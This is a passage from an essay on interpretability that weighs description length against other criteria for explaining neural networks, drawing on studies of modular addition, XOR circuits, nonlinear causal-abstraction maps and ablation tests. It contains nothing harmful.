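The formula (a + b) mod 113 gives the adding network's answer to every possible pair, so it is behaviourally faithful and testing it on new inputs cannot rule it out. Gauderis and colleagues also want an account's intermediate values to match the network's activations closely at each layer, but the formula has none.

A strong reply in defense of the compression view is that Alice is sending too little data. Suppose she also has to send the network's 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million numbers. Bob can work out from the formula which logit should be highest, but this accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the logits if the five cosines are about equally strong. The clock procedure accounts for 95%. At the same precision, it saves about two bits per logit compared with the formula, or three million bits overall, and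 takes under a thousand bits to state.

However, requiring Alice to send what happens inside the network increases the recipe's advantage. The clock procedure needs corrections for the remaining 5% of the variance, which would take 1.4 million bits even at one bit per logit. The recipe takes 32,000 bits and needs no corrections.

| Description | Length in bits | What Bob can get from it |
|---|---|---|
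| Weight file | 7,300,000 | answers and activations |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1,800,000 | probably the same answers, and similar activations |
| Training recipe | 32,000 | answers and activations, after repeating the training |
| Clock procedure | under 1,000 | answers, and 95% of the variance in the logits |
| Formula | 160 | answers |

The formula gives the shortest total if Bob needs only the answers, and the recipe does if he needs the exact logits. The clock procedure gives the shortest total only if we ask for the logits, allow some error in them and exclude programs that take as long to run as the training. Someone who wants to know how the network adds has good reason to set these conditions, but information theory does not require them.

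### Many accounts that fit

Even detailed data about a network's activations may not settle which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tried subsets of its units and connections, deleting everything else, and found 85 that still gave perfect answers. For each subset, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values matched the units' activations. They found an average of 536 possible interpretations per subset, or 45,543 in total.

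They also worked in the opposite direction, taking two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching the network for activations that behaved like each gate. Both ways fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. Most of these accounts contradict one another, because they involve different gates or place the same gates in different units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from subsets of the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from the gates. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working subsets. Some of these interpretations might fail a stricter test, since the researchers deleted everything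 outside a subset at once and didn't try leaving some of it in place.

They report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit. The Bayesian argument for short descriptions does give a reason to penalize the extra unit. If the unit makes the description 5 bits longer, the explanation is 32 times less probable, provided the code lengths reflect how plausible each explanation was beforehand.

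The shortest account of a network can be the most probable one and still be almost certainly wrong if it has many rivals. Suppose a thousand other accounts fit equally well, each is 5 bits longer, and one of the accounts must be right. If each extra bit halves an account's probability, each rival is 1/32 as probable as the shortest, and together the rivals are about 31 times as probable. The shortest then has about a 3% chance of being right.

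Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more general problem with a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher first chooses a map that matches a step of the algorithm to some part of the network's activations. She then runs the network on two inputs and copies that part from the first run into the second. The network's output should now match what the algorithm would give on the second input if it took the value of that step from the first. The test's score is the share of cases in which the two outputs match.

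Researchers usually require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, no layer may lose information about the input, and for every layer, each possible output must result from some setting of that layer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They consider these conditions reasonable but acknowledge that some networks violate them.

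Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", the right continuation is Ann. The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with nonlinear maps the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size, with scores of up to 100%. An untrained model has learned nothing about the task, so the fit must have come from the map.

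Nonlinear maps also removed evidence about where in the network a step takes place. In a small network that checks whether the inputs are equal in both of two pairs or in neither, linear maps fitted two of the algorithms much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. The difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

A good defense of description length is that the map is part of the description, so its length should count. The same experiments give some evidence for this, because the map could be simpler as the 410-million-weight model learned more. A map that was itself an eight-layer network fitted almost perfectly throughout training. Smaller nonlinear maps fitted perfectly only later in training, and linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained.

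Counting the map's length doesn't settle how complicated a map may be before it starts performing the network's task itself. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers debated the same question about probes, small models that read information from activations. Some proposed scoring probes by description length, but the debate was never resolved. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

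Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that several accounts fit. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which are based on different quantities but give identical predictions. Similarly, several accounts of a network may all be good enough for prediction and control. But accounts that place the same gate in different units differ on which unit an engineer should change to alter the network's behaviour, so the engineer needs to know which account is right.

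### Explanations run one way

Philosophers found a related problem with an older theory of explanation. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise it, Hempel and Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument whose premises include at least one general law. The law can't be an accidental truth, such as the fact that every member of a certain school board is bald.

The standard counterexample, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, is a flagpole and its shadow. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. We can derive the height from the shadow just as easily, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Both derivations use the same law and angle and differ only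 in which length they start from, so their descriptions are equally long.

Kitcher's answer compares whole sets of argument patterns instead of single arguments. We can explain an object's height by how people made it or how it grew, and this pattern also covers poles that stand in the dark. A pattern that derives heights from shadows would add no new conclusions, so Kitcher leaves it out to keep the set small. But this doesn't help when one pattern works in both directions. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' past positions from their present ones in the same way they derive future positions, yet most people would say that the past explains the present.

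Derivations can also run in either direction inside a network. In the adding network, the final weights compute the logits from cosines in the hidden layer. A researcher could also recover the cosines from the logits by working out how strongly each frequency appears in them. Both derivations can be short and accurate, but only the first follows the order in which the network computes. The direction is easier to settle here than in most sciences, because the architecture determines which numbers the network computes from which others. Changing the hidden layer's activations changes the logits, but not the other way around.

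Someone who measures explanations by length can also require an explanation to compute things in the same order as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a similar requirement, a step-by-step causal chain. Such a requirement rules out short descriptions that do not explain, but it adds a criterion other than length.

### Tests that tell the cases apart

An account should work on inputs that its author didn't use to devise it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish new data of a familiar kind from data that someone deliberately seeks out because it might refute the account. The distinction mattered in Sutter and colleagues' experiment on names, where nonlinear maps scored well on new sentences that reused names from training but poorly on names that hadn't appeared in training. A decomposition with one made-up part per training input would also fail on new inputs, because it has no part for them.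 The formula for modular addition would work on them, as would a quantised copy or a network retrained from the recipe.

**Interventions on named parts.** If an account assigns a job to part of the network, removing that part should disrupt that job in particular. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their language model closes an angle bracket in the text `< u , v`. The model gave the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547, and parts of the third attention layer seemed to carry information about which kind of bracket was open. After they removed the layer's output parts at that position, the probability of the angle bracket fell to 0.02, while that of a round closing bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of a square one from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer favored the correct kind, as the account would lead us to expect.

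An incorrect account would be unlikely to predict exactly how the network fails after an intervention. The formula for modular addition can't predict such failures because it doesn't refer to any part of the network. A derivation that runs from the logits back to the hidden layer would make false predictions. But Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on untrained models, which shows that a successful intervention is weak evidence if the researcher trained a complicated map to make it succeed. The researcher should settle on the account, including the map, before testing it.

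**Partial ablation.** An explanation may work when the rest of the network is removed, but fail when some of the rest is present. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 parts that were enough to predict the closing bracket after `< u , v` when they removed all the others. The prediction failed completely when an adversary could choose how much of each other part to keep. When they selected parts with the adversary running, using the same text cut off after the `u`, they needed 162.

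The 14 parts are a meaningful selection, since removing one pair of them in the hidden layers lowered the probability of the angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. But Bushnaq and colleagues think the small set shows only some of the main pathways and gives a very incomplete account of the computation. Measuring only the average error with everything else removed would not have shown the difference.

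Someone who understands a part of a network should be able to predict what changing it will do. Bushnaq and colleagues found several parts that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face. They rewrote the output half of one part so that it would raise the score of the letter "o", which completes a surprised face. The model then predicted "o" after these characters with high probability, without further training.

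Bushnaq and colleagues compared their hand edit with LoRA, a standard technique, which they used to train a small addition to the same weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the model's predictions less than the hand edit did near the emoticons, but more on other text. With 947, it disturbed them less in both places. People can therefore change a network's behaviour without understanding the network, so a successful edit is evidence for an account only if the account predicted the result. Bushnaq and colleagues also admit that they chose an example that suited their method. A harder test would be to predict the edit's side effects as well, which they only measured.

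A quantised copy can pass all the other tests, because someone can run it on new inputs, remove its parts and edit it much as she would the original. A network retrained from the recipe can pass them too. Both fail only the test of whether a person who has the description, but can't run the network, predicts its behaviour better than before. We could test this by giving one group the description and another group examples of inputs and outputs, with equal time to study them, then asking both groups about new inputs and the effects of removing parts. For the adding network, people with the formula should get every answer right. People with the clock procedure should also be able to work out which wrong answers would score nearly as high as the right one if only one frequency remained.

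Interpretability researchers have mostly used programs in place of human readers. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model pick the odd one out among pieces of text, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced the strengths of dictionary entries with a program's predictions. Both methods score descriptions of single parts, and a language model may understand an explanation that people can't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers also judge autoencoders by how useful they are for tasks such as removing knowledge from a model, but a method can be useful without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

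The closest evidence about people comes from researchers who traced how a sparse model closes brackets and correctly predicted its errors on very long lists. They knew the model well, and they didn't compare their predictions with those of people who had only seen examples of its behaviour.
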